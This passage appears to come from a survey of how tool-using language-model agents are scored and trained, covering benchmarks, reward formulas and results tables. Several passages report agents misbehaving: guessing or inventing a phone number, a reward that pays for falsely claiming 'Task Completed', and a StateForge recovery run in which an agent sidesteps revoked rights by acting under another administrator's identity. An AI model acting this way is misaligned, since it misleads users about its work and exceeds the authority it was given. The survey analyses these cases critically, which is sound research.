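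Part of this large contrast comes from how success is measured. Success here means τ-bench's score, which depends mainly on the final database. An extra or missing write usually changes the database, but an extra or missing read can't. If run E were in the data, it would count as evidence that skipping a lookup does no harm. The read counts in the references are also partly arbitrary, since Cuadron and colleagues removed unneeded searches and calculations from several of them. This kind of noise tends to make an effect look smaller than it is.

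Their safeguard provides better evidence that writes deserve extra care. Before each write call, it reminds the agent of the relevant rules and asks the user to confirm. Write calls make up only 14–18% of the steps, so the user isn't interrupted too often. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminders, to 68.7% with the confirmations and to 78.7% with both. Some of each gain may come from a third component, which trims the conversation history.

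### A reward that forbids acting too early

The safeguard works from outside the model, but training can teach the model itself to get the facts before it acts. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may notice that information is missing and act anyway. In tests where the user had left out a required value, Qwen3-8B mentioned the gap in its reasoning 95% of the time but asked for the value in only 65% of its responses. In one response, it concluded that it should ask for the user's phone number, then called the tool with an invented one.

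They took existing tool-use conversations and edited them into about 30,000 training examples of five kinds. In some, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In others, the user has to supply a value, a tool has to supply it, no suitable tool exists, or the task is already done. When the example requires the agent to carry out a particular call, the reward for a run $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \gamma^{k-1}\, \alpha(\tau)\, c(\tau) & \text{if the call succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

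Here $k$ is the step at which the agent makes the call, and $\gamma = 0.8$, so each extra step reduces the reward by 20%. The factor $\alpha$ is 0.5 if the agent made unnecessary calls and 1 otherwise. The factor $c$ is 1 if the agent then continues or stops as it should, and 0 otherwise. If the agent makes the call before it has obtained the required information, the run ends immediately with a reward of zero.

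Suppose the next task is to text Ana, the service is on and the agent doesn't have her number. An agent that searches the contacts and then sends the text gets 0.8. One that also makes a pointless tool call, without using an extra step, gets 0.4. One that guesses the number gets 0, even if the guess is right. If the owner has already given the number, an agent that sends the text straight away gets 1, while one that searches the contacts first gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The reward discourages needless lookups as well as guesses.

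The method uses GRPO, so a group of runs with equal rewards provides no training signal. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues therefore added a second signal for individual tokens. They paired most examples that require a question, a lookup or a refusal with a version in which the agent can act at once. For each token the model writes, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely that token is in each version, given a description of the right behaviour there. The token gets a positive weight if it is more likely in the actual situation and a negative weight if it is more likely in the other version. If the model writes that it already has the number when it doesn't, the tokens in that sentence can get negative weights even in a run that ends well.

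One test of Qwen3-8B used 300 pairs of situations. The agent had to look something up in one situation of each pair and already had the information in the other.

| Training | Looks up what is missing | Acts when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 96.9% |
| ToolRL | 74.3% | 96.9% |
| The reward above | 81.9% | 97.8% |
| The reward and the token signal | 88.2% | 97.0% |

These pairs came from the pool of training examples, so the results may overstate performance in the last two rows. A separate test used conversations kept out of training to check whether models asked the user for missing values. Among responses that recognised that a value was missing, 68.8% asked a correct question without training, 70.4% with ToolRL and 83.2% with the full method.

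ToolRL's poor results seem to come more from its training data than from its reward formula. About 87% of its training examples require immediate action, and fewer than 4% require a question or a lookup. When Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues used ToolRL's reward on their own examples, its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL rose from 48.9% to 53.0%. Their own reward also reached 53.0% without the token signal, and 55.2% with it. Apparently, any of these rewards can teach an agent to wait only if its training includes situations in which acting immediately is wrong.

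Training with the reward alone also made the models invent tool calls slightly more often when they had no tools, at all three model sizes tested. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 59.8% to 62.2%. Adding the token signal brought it down to 56.1%.

### Requirements and habits

An obvious objection to scoring an agent's steps is that some "required" steps are just the way one person happened to do the task. During StateAlign's training, for example, the agent receives a lookup's result only if the tool's name and certain arguments match a recorded call. An agent that looked for Ana's number in an old message instead of the contacts might find nothing and fail.

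Sharma and colleagues found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect τ²-bench scores. But by far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the agent's instructions forbid but no customer would mind. In 11 other cases, the agent did its own arithmetic instead of using the calculator, as when it correctly added $248 and $259. Their system also marked an agent down for not rechecking two reservations after cancelling them. The rechecking step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task.

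Even a written policy may not settle what the agent should do. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that τ²-bench's airline policy allows more than one defensible action in 7 of the 50 airline tasks. For example, customers can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can upgrade the cabin, and the policy doesn't say whether they may upgrade first and then change the flights. A later revision of the benchmark accepts this workaround in one task and rejects it in another. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at the seven ambiguous tasks and 65% of its attempts at the rest, while the gap between the two groups of tasks was only about five points for the other two models. Checking the agent's procedure doesn't avoid the problem, because the check relies on the same policy. In one of Kimi's "corrupt successes", it said that basic economy tickets couldn't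 be modified and didn't mention the cabin upgrade.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent may upgrade a booking to business class so that the customer can cancel it. *Soteria* (2026) treats the upgrade as a violation, but Cuadron and colleagues' corrected reference includes it as a required step for what appears to be the same reservation. The run in *Soteria* passed τ²-bench's database comparison, so the benchmark's own solution presumably includes the upgrade too.

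Much of the objection disappears if the designer requires the agent to obtain certain information rather than make a particular call. For example, the near-miss detector accepts any of three ways to confirm that a reservation is in business class: fetching its details, asking for the cabin type or listing all of the customer's reservations. In the dentist task, the designer could require that Ana's number appear in a tool's reply or in the owner's messages before the agent uses it. An agent that found the number in an old message would pass, and run E would still fail.

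A designer who prefers to check only the final state can give Ana a new random number for every attempt. The check will then catch nearly every agent that skips the lookup, because a lucky guess is so unlikely. But this doesn't work for consent. If an agent sends a patient's records to a clinic without asking, the database looks the same whether the patient would have agreed or not. The designer has to check that the agent asked before sending anything.

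## What happens to redundant, failed and repeated calls?

Agents also make calls that a task doesn't need. In run C, the agent searches the contacts a second time and finds nothing new, and its first attempt to send fails because the service is off. In run F, the agent texts Ana twice. Agents also undo their own writes, for instance by switching Wi-Fi off and on again when they suspect a network problem.

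The table shows how each of these would change run A's score. For precision here, each reference call can match at most one call in the run.

| Added to run A | Exact match | Recall | Precision | Milestones | Database equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second contact search | 0 | 5/5 | 5/6 | 1 | pass |
| A failed attempt to send, later corrected | 0 | 5/5 | 5/6 | 1 | pass |
| Both of these (run C) | 0 | 5/5 | 5/7 | 1 | pass |
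| Wi-Fi switched off and on again | 0 | 5/5 | 5/7 | 1 | pass |
| A second text to Ana (run F) | 0 | 5/5 | 5/6 | 1 | fail |

Exact match fails all of these runs, and recall ignores the additions. Precision is the same whether the extra call is a second search or a second text, though only the second text bothers Ana. Like recall, the training reward that Liu and colleagues use in *MATCH* neither rises nor falls when a call has no counterpart in the reference.

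A database equality check flags only the duplicate text. Milestones and simple assertions let it pass unless the designer adds a guard against extra changes, and even a guard can easily miss it. For example, Lu and colleagues' scorer can check that the message database stays the same between the stored-message milestone and the agent's closing reply. But the scorer picks the snapshots that give the highest score, so it may place that milestone after the second text, when nothing further changes. It is safer to define a minefield that is triggered when two messages are stored.

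A final-state check can also miss writes that the agent reversed. If the phone had a tool for deleting messages, an agent could send Ana a second text, delete it and pass the check, although Ana would still have received both texts.

### Failed calls that the agent corrects

In one WorkBench task, the user asks for a new item on the "Front end" board and the agent writes "Front End". The tool replies that this board doesn't exist but "Front end" does, and the agent repeats the call with the right name. Styles and colleagues use this run to argue that call matching is unfair. Exact matching would fail the run, but in-order matching would pass it because it contains the correct call.

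An agent can also learn what to do from a failed call. Lu and colleagues expect agents to discover disabled settings by trial and error, as happens in run C. In run A, which looks tidier, the agent switches the service on without having checked whether it is off, since none of its first three calls reveals this.

Other failed calls give the agent no new information. In one ToolSandbox run, GPT-4 needed the phone's location, but location service was off and low battery mode prevented it from turning the service on. After dealing with low battery mode, GPT-4 asked for the location again without first turning on location service, even though it already had the information it needed to avoid this error. A criterion that counts failed calls treats this failure the same as one that gives the agent new information.

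### What extra calls cost

A tool's reply stays in the text that the model processes at every later turn, so a 1,000-token reply with ten turns to go adds about 10,000 tokens of processing. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of a call as compounding for this reason. The agent also usually has to wait for each reply before continuing, and every call puts load on the service that answers it. Training with GRPO multiplies the processing, waiting and load because it runs each task many times.

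Ye and colleagues had a language model label the calls in 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions that need web searches, file reading and calculation. It labelled 68% of them as calls that could be deleted or merged with a neighbour without losing evidence for the answer. The most common of these, calls that returned nothing new, were the least harmful. Repeated calls were more closely associated with wrong answers. Some agents got stuck in a loop until they reached the 20-call limit, and almost all runs that reached it ended in a wrong answer.

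ToolSandbox's milestones don't measure efficiency, so Lu and colleagues report the average number of turns separately. Claude 3 Opus averaged 11.6 turns and Mistral 7B averaged 11.8, but they scored 69.2 and 29.8. An agent can keep its count low by giving up or by announcing success too early. Lu and colleagues recommend comparing turn counts only between models with similar scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 65.6 and averaged 13.7 turns, is a fairer comparison for Opus.

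### Do agents trained only on results call tools too often?

A reward based only on the result gives a correct run the same score whether it makes two calls or nine. Because extra calls carry no penalty, training reinforces them if they make a correct answer even slightly more likely.

Call counts sometimes rise sharply. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, a 2026 study of mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls during training on final answers. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured the searches of agents trained with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.28 searches out of a possible 4 when trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, and 1.70 when trained with GRPO. The number of calls therefore depends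 on the training method as well as the reward.

In other experiments, the number of calls stayed flat or fell. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same result-only training to three versions of a model, which had first learned from examples with few, some or many calls. Among runs that used tools, the few-call version stayed near 1.1 calls, the middle version fell from about 2.4 to 1.6, and the many-call version fell from about 4 to between 2.3 and 3.5. All three reached about the same training accuracy. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question.

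*CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer within a fixed number of steps, and their runs became 33–45% shorter without any reward for efficiency. But the agents also increased their calls per step from one to between 1.4 and 1.9. If length means steps, the total number of calls hardly changed, and the agents saved waiting time by making more calls in each step.

Result-only rewards therefore don't always cause overuse. With these rewards, the number of calls depends on the starting model, the training method and any limit the environment sets.

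### Weighting success by the number of calls: OTC-PO

Wang and colleagues' remedy, OTC-PO, multiplies the score for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls. With GRPO, let $m$ be the number of calls in a run and $n$ the smallest number in any correct run of the same task so far. When $n$ is above zero, the factor simplifies to

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right)$$

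It is 1 when $m = n$, 0.87 when the agent makes twice as many calls as necessary, and 0.71 at three times as many. PPO doesn't compare several runs of one task, so that version uses

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m+c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of 4, one call gives 0.87 and four give 0.5. The GRPO version uses the same cosine if some correct run made no calls at all.

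Because the two scores are multiplied, a wrong answer scores zero however few calls it took. When Wang and colleagues added the scores instead, the model learned to collect reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) does deduct 0.5 for each call that a language model judges unnecessary. If these penalties simply add up, two unnecessary calls cancel out a correct answer.

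These are the results on the general-knowledge questions:

| Model and method | Correct, result-only reward | Searches | Correct, OTC-PO | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 40.3% | 1.74 | 35.5% | 1.01 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 40.4% | 1.43 | 44.4% | 1.01 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 44.9% | 3.28 | 44.6% | 1.04 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 39.9% | 1.70 | 44.4% | 0.99 |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO made two thirds fewer searches with almost no loss of accuracy, while the smaller model's accuracy fell by nearly five points. Wang and colleagues also report "tool productivity", the number of correct answers per call, which rose by 51% for the smaller model even though it answered fewer questions correctly. Productivity has the same weakness as a turn count, because an agent can improve either one by putting less effort into the task.

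The dentist task shows another problem. Suppose a final-state check decides success, and a group consists of runs A, B, C and E. All of them pass. Run E has the fewest calls because the agent guessed Ana's number, so $n = 4$.

| Run | Calls | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (guesses the number) | 4 | 1.00 | +0.9 |
| A (follows the reference) | 5 | 0.98 | +0.4 |
| B (different order) | 5 | 0.98 | +0.4 |
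| C (failed send, then recovery) | 7 | 0.91 | −1.7 |

Every run did what the owner asked, and the rewards are close together. But GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences, so it would reinforce guessing most strongly and discourage recovering from an error.

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, object to single combined rewards on different grounds. They argue that a strong penalty suppresses necessary calls, while a weak one has little effect because the differences between correct and incorrect runs are much larger. The point about weak penalties holds only for groups with mixed results. If every run succeeds, the calls are the only source of variation, and even a tiny penalty has its full effect after the division.

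Yan and colleagues compute separate advantages for correctness and efficiency. A correct run with $T$ calls gets an efficiency reward of $1/(T+1)$, which they compare only with the rewards of other correct runs. On questions about images, they report that tool use fell from 98% with ordinary GRPO to 2%, with better accuracy. The model could answer many of these questions from the image alone, whereas an agent has to call a tool to move a dentist reminder.

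### Rewarding necessary evidence

Counting calls doesn't show which ones were worth making. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use a stronger model to list the facts each question requires, based on the agent's earlier attempts. Each entry names what the agent must look for, the tool that should find it, and the information the agent must take from the reply.

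During training, a language model judges whether each call aims at a listed fact and whether the agent's next thought contains it. For a question with $N$ facts, the reward for the path is

$$R = \frac{0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D}{N}$$

$H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of facts the agent obtained, and $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number it looked for. In the version used for training, $D$ counts repeated attempts to find a fact the agent still lacks, and $M$ counts calls that don't target a missing fact, including searches for something the agent already knows. The total reward is the answer reward plus the format reward plus half of $R$.

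The smaller penalty for $D$ avoids discouraging useful retries. If another attempt has probability $p$ of finding the missing fact, it changes the expected value of $R$ by $(0.7p - 0.1)/N$. The agent should try again when $p$ is above 1/7, because the change is then positive.

Long and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that could crop images, search by image and search for text. They then had a language model label every call in 300 runs per version:

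| Share of calls | Untrained | Evidence reward, no charge for repeats | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.9% | 13.5% | 1.0% |
| Off-goal | 4.2% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong tool | 24.6% | 17.9% | 14.5% |
| Evidence returned but unused | 2.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Necessary and used | 63.8% | 60.2% | 78.8% |

Without the penalty for repeats, training made the model more repetitive than it was at the start. People checked these labels and the language model's scoring of answers in 100 cases, and agreed with the language model on 97%.

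A version rewarded for aiming at the right facts, but not for obtaining them, averaged 5.36 calls per question, compared with 1.55 under the full reward. Its accuracy on search questions was 34.6% instead of 59.4%. During training, its reward for the path rose while its answers got much worse. In one run, its first search returned the release date of the game *Stray* on Nintendo Switch, but it made eight more searches for the date before answering correctly. The fully trained agent searched once.

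A version trained only on answers made 3.11 calls per question and was about as accurate overall as the full version. But Long and colleagues trained it on fewer examples, so the reward may not be the only reason for the halving of calls.

### Judging efficiency without a reference

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, which needs neither a reference sequence nor the list of facts that Long and colleagues' method requires for every question. TRACE records the tool, input and output of every call in an "evidence bank". Once the agent has answered correctly, a language model picks out the smallest set of entries that supports the answer. Efficiency is the size of that set divided by the size of the bank.

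Run C has seven entries. The second contact search is clearly unnecessary, but the judge could reasonably keep the failed send, because its error message is why the agent turned on the service. The score would be 6/7 if the judge keeps the failed send and 5/7 if the judge discards it. TRACE also scores adaptivity, which is whether the agent acknowledged a tool's failure and tried something sensible next. Run C should score well on adaptivity.

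To test the method, Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps into efficient runs and asked models to find them. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 94.6% of steps correctly with the evidence bank and 86.1% without it. On a second dataset, the bank made no real difference to Claude's accuracy but helped a small Llama model considerably. Inserted steps are probably easier to spot than the unnecessary steps agents produce themselves.

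TRACE can only find waste within the route the agent took. An agent that reaches the answer in ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, gets full marks even if another tool would have given the answer in one.

### When penalties remove useful calls

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO on newer models. At 27 billion parameters, the agent's calls fell to 0.01 per run after 300 training steps. OTC-PO's target is the number of calls in the shortest correct run, so one lucky answer from memory can lower it to zero. Once every run in a group makes no calls, the efficiency factor no longer distinguishes them. The 4-billion-parameter model still made some calls, but on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two documents, its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 and its accuracy from 45.2% to 30.6%.

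Their own method, CARE-PO, fixes a budget of calls $B$ for each task before training. A correct run earns

$$1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

where $S$ is the number of calls, with repeated ones counted twice, and $\text{Cov}$ is the share of the required evidence that the agent found. The factor $\gamma$ sets the price of a call, and users can later choose between a cheaper and a more thorough agent by adding a tag to the prompt.

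For the dentist task, suppose the budget is five calls, $\gamma = 1$, and the required evidence is the reminder's identifier and Ana's number. Run A scores 1. Run E skips a call but misses half the evidence, so it scores 0.85, and guessing no longer gives an advantage. Run C scores only 0.73 because it makes seven calls and the repeated search counts twice.

On GAIA, the setting of the 9-billion-parameter model that makes fewer calls cut the average from 8.26 to 3.42, while accuracy fell only from 40.2% to 39.8%. More than half of the reduction came from runs that would otherwise have reached the 20-call limit. But according to the labels, 21% of the calls it removed were necessary. The same model became less accurate on all four sets of questions that mostly need just two facts, where there was less waste to remove. On one set, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

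*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, before training stabilizes, standard methods, especially PPO, often cut tool use quickly but make accuracy lower or less stable.

Such penalties probably harm agents that change records more than agents that answer questions. Most of the failed runs in Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests involved an error or lookup that the agent didn't recover from, so those agents needed to retry more effectively, not less often. Ye and colleagues classify rechecking a confirmed result as removable. That makes sense for a trivia question, but a patient whose agent has just rebooked an operation might want the extra check.

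## How much credit does an unfinished task earn?

Agents can also make too few tool calls. In run D, the agent moves the reminder, finds Ana's number and turns on cellular service, but never sends the text. The table compares run D's scores with those of run E, where the agent guesses the number correctly and Ana gets her message.

| Criterion | Run D (never sends) | Run E (guesses the number) |
|---|---|---|
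| Recall of the reference calls | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Milestones reached | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Required state changes made | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Binary final-state check | 0 | 1 |

The four milestones are moving the reminder, looking up Ana, turning on cellular service and storing the message. The milestone score averages them with equal weights, as in ToolSandbox. The three state changes are the reminder's new time, the cellular setting and the new message. Runs D and E have the same milestone score, although one owner still has a text to send and the other has nothing left to do.

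A tester can report all four numbers, but a training reward has to be a single number. Whether run D earns 0, 2/3 or 3/4 affects what the agent learns from it.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose GRPO samples eight runs of a task and all of them end like run D. A binary final-state check scores every run 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Eight successes would also give advantages of 0, but *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out that those runs already contain the right behaviour, while a group of failures has no success to reinforce.

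The wait for a first success grows quickly with the length of the task. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) works this out for a simple case, in which the agent must get $H$ actions in a row right and has no spare steps. If each action is right with probability $p$, a group of $K$ runs contains at least one success with probability

$$q = 1 - (1 - p^H)^K$$

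and the first such group arrives after $1/q$ groups on average. With five calls and $p = 0.8$, 96% of groups of eight contain a success. With 69 calls, the expected wait is about 5 groups at $p = 0.95$, 180 groups at 0.9 and 600,000 groups at 0.8.

Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic. The model may also start making progress on a stalled task, because training on other tasks keeps changing it. But groups with no success aren't rare. *Tev* (2026) reports pass rates of roughly 10% or lower for untrained open models on its long tasks. For groups of eight attempts, the share with no success is 43% at a 10% pass rate and 66% at 5%.

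A single success gives training a signal, but all the failed runs still get the same advantage. The successful run gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. *SEAL* (2026) proves that failed runs get equal advantages no matter how they differ. Run D's four useful calls therefore become slightly less likely, just like the calls of a run that achieved nothing. The successful run probably contains the same calls, and its larger advantage may outweigh this decrease.

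### StateForge: credit for each correct change

*StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for each required change it makes to the stored data. To build a task, a program first runs a reference sequence of calls in a simulated environment and records the state difference as the target, which the agent never sees. A generator then writes a request that describes the outcome without prescribing the calls. An audit checks that the target covers everything the request asks for, and that each change in the target was either requested or follows necessarily from the request.

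The reward for a run is

$$R_{\text{goal}} = \frac{M}{N + U}$$

where $N$ is the number of changes in the target, $M$ is the number the agent got right, and $U$ is a penalty for unexpected changes. A changed field adds 1 to $U$. An added or deleted record adds the number of values it contains, so deleting a large record costs more than altering one field. In Fei and colleagues' own example, a task needs two changes, and the agent makes one of them and adds an unrelated record with two values. It scores 1/(2 + 2) = 1/4.

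For the dentist task, suppose the reference leaves the service on, and each message is a record with two values (the number and the text) under a random identifier. The rewards are then:

| What the agent leaves behind | $M$ | $U$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes (runs A, B, C and E) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| No text (run D) | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Everything done, but the service switched off again (run G) | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
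| Everything done, but the reminder set to 3 am | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two texts to Ana (run F) | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| One text, to a wrong number | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Run D now scores below run E, which is an improvement over milestone scoring. But run D also scores above run F, even though few owners would rather have no text sent than two. Run G ties with run D, although some owners would like run G best.

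Some of these numbers depend on how the phone stores its data. If a message record had ten values instead of two, run F would score 3/13, or 0.23. If the phone numbered its messages in sequence, a text to a stranger would be stored where the reference has the text to Ana. The program would treat it as a wrong value in the right place, with no penalty, and the run would score 0.67. The program gives credit for a list only if the whole list matches, so an agent that adds nine of ten guests to an invitation gets no credit for them if the guests are stored as a list.

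The full training reward is $0.9\,R_{\text{goal}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$. The format score is the share of valid calls minus several deductions, including one if the agent's last message doesn't end with the words "Task Completed". If all its calls are valid, run D earns 0.70 when the agent falsely says it has finished, and less when it admits that it hasn't sent the text. Among runs that all stop at the same point, this could be the only difference in reward, and GRPO would magnify it by dividing by the standard deviation.

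#### Training and results

Fei and colleagues built 544 environments with about 51 tools each, and 1,697 tasks whose reference sequences average 69 tool calls. They left out tasks that produce no net change to the records, so training on this data never rewards an agent for correctly leaving the records alone.

The models first learned by imitation from 34,782 examples, each a single agent turn from a successful run. At this stage, a run counted as successful only if it made every required change and no others. The runs came in equal parts from three conditions. In "direct" runs, the agent got the whole request at the start. In "progressive" runs, it got each new part only after finishing the previous one. In "recovery" runs, a program interfered partway through, for example by undoing a completed change. The models then trained with GRPO on the graded reward, using only complete requests.

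| Model | Stage | τ²-bench | Shopping | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Untrained | 84.4% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| | Imitation | 85.3% | 42.5% | 27.0% |
| | GRPO | 91.2% | 43.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Untrained | 88.9% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| | Imitation | 90.6% | 45.8% | 26.6% |
| | GRPO | 91.7% | 46.7% | 26.8% |

GRPO's one large gain is 5.8 points for the smaller model on τ²-bench. Most of it came from retail tasks, where success rose from 78.9% to 89.5%. In the shopping test, the agent must fill a cart within a budget and other constraints. The scores on this test are all multiples of 1/120, so GRPO's gain there appears to be one extra correct cart for each model.

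These results don't show that partial credit helped, because Fei and colleagues didn't train a version with a binary reward on the same tasks. The gain on τ²-bench could come from reinforcement learning itself. Their ablations vary only the imitation examples. With direct runs alone, the smaller model's shopping score rose to 40.8%, but its τ²-bench score fell from 84.4% to 80.2%. Adding progressive runs brought the scores to 43.3% and 84.9%, and adding recovery runs as well brought them to 42.5% and 85.3%. Imitation data from two earlier projects, EnvFactory and EnvScaler, lowered the τ²-bench score by 10 and 16 points, though those sets were also smaller.

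In one recovery run, the agent has to remove an amenity from a hotel's record and put it back, but the program has silently revoked the administrator rights of the user the agent is acting for. After two refusals, the agent looks up other accounts, finds an active administrator and repeats the call under that person's identity. The final state is correct, so the run counts as a good example. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that a matching state doesn't establish that an action was authorised.

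### ADMIRE: milestones from successful runs

StateForge needs a reference solution for every task, while ADMIRE, the method in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, gets its milestones from the agent's own successful attempts. ADMIRE trains agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots and tapping, swiping or typing.

When a run succeeds, GPT-4o turns it into an ordered list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list if a later run succeeds by a better route. During training, a small language model compares the description of each action with the next milestone, which counts as reached if their similarity exceeds 0.75. On 500 hand-labelled pairs, this test was 81% accurate. GPT-4o was 85% accurate but took about 70 times as long.

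Only the next milestone on the list can match, so order matters more than in a milestone graph. Suppose the list for the dentist task follows run A: move the reminder, look up Ana, turn on service, send the message. An agent that works in run B's order but stops before sending has done as much as run D. But it looked up Ana and turned on service before moving the reminder, so those two steps don't count and it has reached one milestone out of four.

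ADMIRE then treats successes and failures differently. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone get milestone credit, equal to their similarity score $r_t$. This is meant to keep training from reinforcing pointless taps. In a failed run that reached $k$ of $K$ milestones, every step gets $k/K$, and a step that reaches a milestone gets an extra $0.5\,r_t$. ADMIRE multiplies the milestone credit by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch, then adds it to the outcome score of 0 or 1 and a penalty for malformed actions.

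In run D, each step would earn 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, and a milestone step could earn up to 0.375. If the outcome is added at full weight, each step of a successful run earns at least 1, so finishing earns more. With a milestone weight of 0.9, run D's milestone steps could earn 1.125, more than an ordinary step in a successful run. That may be why performance fell at that weight after staying high between 0.3 and 0.75.

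The experiments compared ADMIRE with a reward for the outcome alone and with a "process" reward, in which GPT-4o scored every step. The models trained in the AndroidWorld environment, which has 116 tasks in real phone apps. The 92 simpler tasks in MobileMiniWob++ tested whether the skill carried over.

| Training | AndroidWorld, 3 billion parameters | AndroidWorld, 7 billion | MobileMiniWob++, 7 billion |
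|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 26.7% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Unlike the StateForge results, these compare partial credit with a binary reward, and partial credit scores about four points higher on AndroidWorld at both model sizes. On the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 14.3% to 9.5% with the outcome reward and rose to 19.0% with ADMIRE. Those percentages are consistent with three, two and four successes out of 21 tasks. In the breakdown by difficulty, outcome training trails ADMIRE by at least six points at every level, but the overall gap is 4.3 points, so the figures can't all describe the same runs.

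The ablations support giving credit to failed runs. Removing the $k/K$ term from failed runs lowered performance the most, and adding it to successful runs also lowered performance. Keeping the weight constant did not. The evidence for revising the milestones is weaker. The larger model averaged 52.2% over the two benchmarks with fixed milestones written by people and 52.6% with revised ones, though the smaller model gained 2.3 points from revision.

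ADMIRE has no milestones for a task until a run succeeds. It can help if the agent has solved the task once and then fails it eight times in a row, but not if the agent has never solved it. StateForge's reward can distinguish failed runs from one another even before any run has succeeded.

### MileGPO: milestones from shared states

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from statistics rather than with GPT-4o. The method merges eight runs of a task into one graph, where each distinct observation is a node and each action that led from one observation to another is an arrow. About 74% of the steps in early training start from a state that several runs share, so the method can compare the results of different choices from the same state.

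GraphGPO credits a step according to how close it brings the agent to the successful final state. A step that reaches the goal earns 10, one that ends a step away earns 2, and one that ends two steps away earns 0.4. Two actions taken from the same state often get the same credit. This happened in 54% of such pairs in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and in 73% in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

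MileGPO breaks such ties in three stages. First it lists the non-final states that successful runs passed through, and scores each state $v$ as

$$S(v) = \max\big(p(v) - \bar p,\, 0\big) + m(v) + 0.25\,C(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the success rate of the runs that visited $v$, $\bar p$ is the success rate of the whole group, $m(v)$ is the share of successful runs that visited $v$, and $C(v)$ measures how well connected the state is. Suppose four of eight runs succeed, and five runs, including all four successes, pass through a state. That state scores (0.8 − 0.5) + 1 = 1.3, plus the connection term. States that only failed runs visited can become "traps" if several failures share them or a run keeps returning to them.

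Next, the method gives each state a potential, which is high when the state is close to a high-scoring milestone. A second potential does the same for traps. With $d$ as the number of steps from the new state to the goal, a step earns

$$r_t = 10 \cdot 0.2^{\,d} + 2.5\,(\delta_t^+ - \delta_t^-)$$

where $\delta_t^+$ is the rise in the milestone potential and $\delta_t^-$ is a quarter of the rise in the trap potential. Falls in either count as zero.

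The third stage corrects a weakness in the scores. Every successful run visits the starting state, so that state scores at least 1 even though reaching it takes no skill. MileGPO therefore checks whether any step into a milestone both brought the agent closer to the goal and led to success more often than the alternatives from the same state. Milestones with such a step gain weight. MileGPO drops the others in ALFWorld, while in WebShop it halves their weight unless at least half the successful runs visited them. Each action's final advantage combines this step credit with the usual comparison of whole runs.

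Qian, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and retrained two competing methods under the same conditions. One of them, GiGPO, compares actions taken from the same state but doesn't build a graph.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| MileGPO without weights or the third stage | 89.7% | 73.8% |
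| MileGPO without the third stage | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

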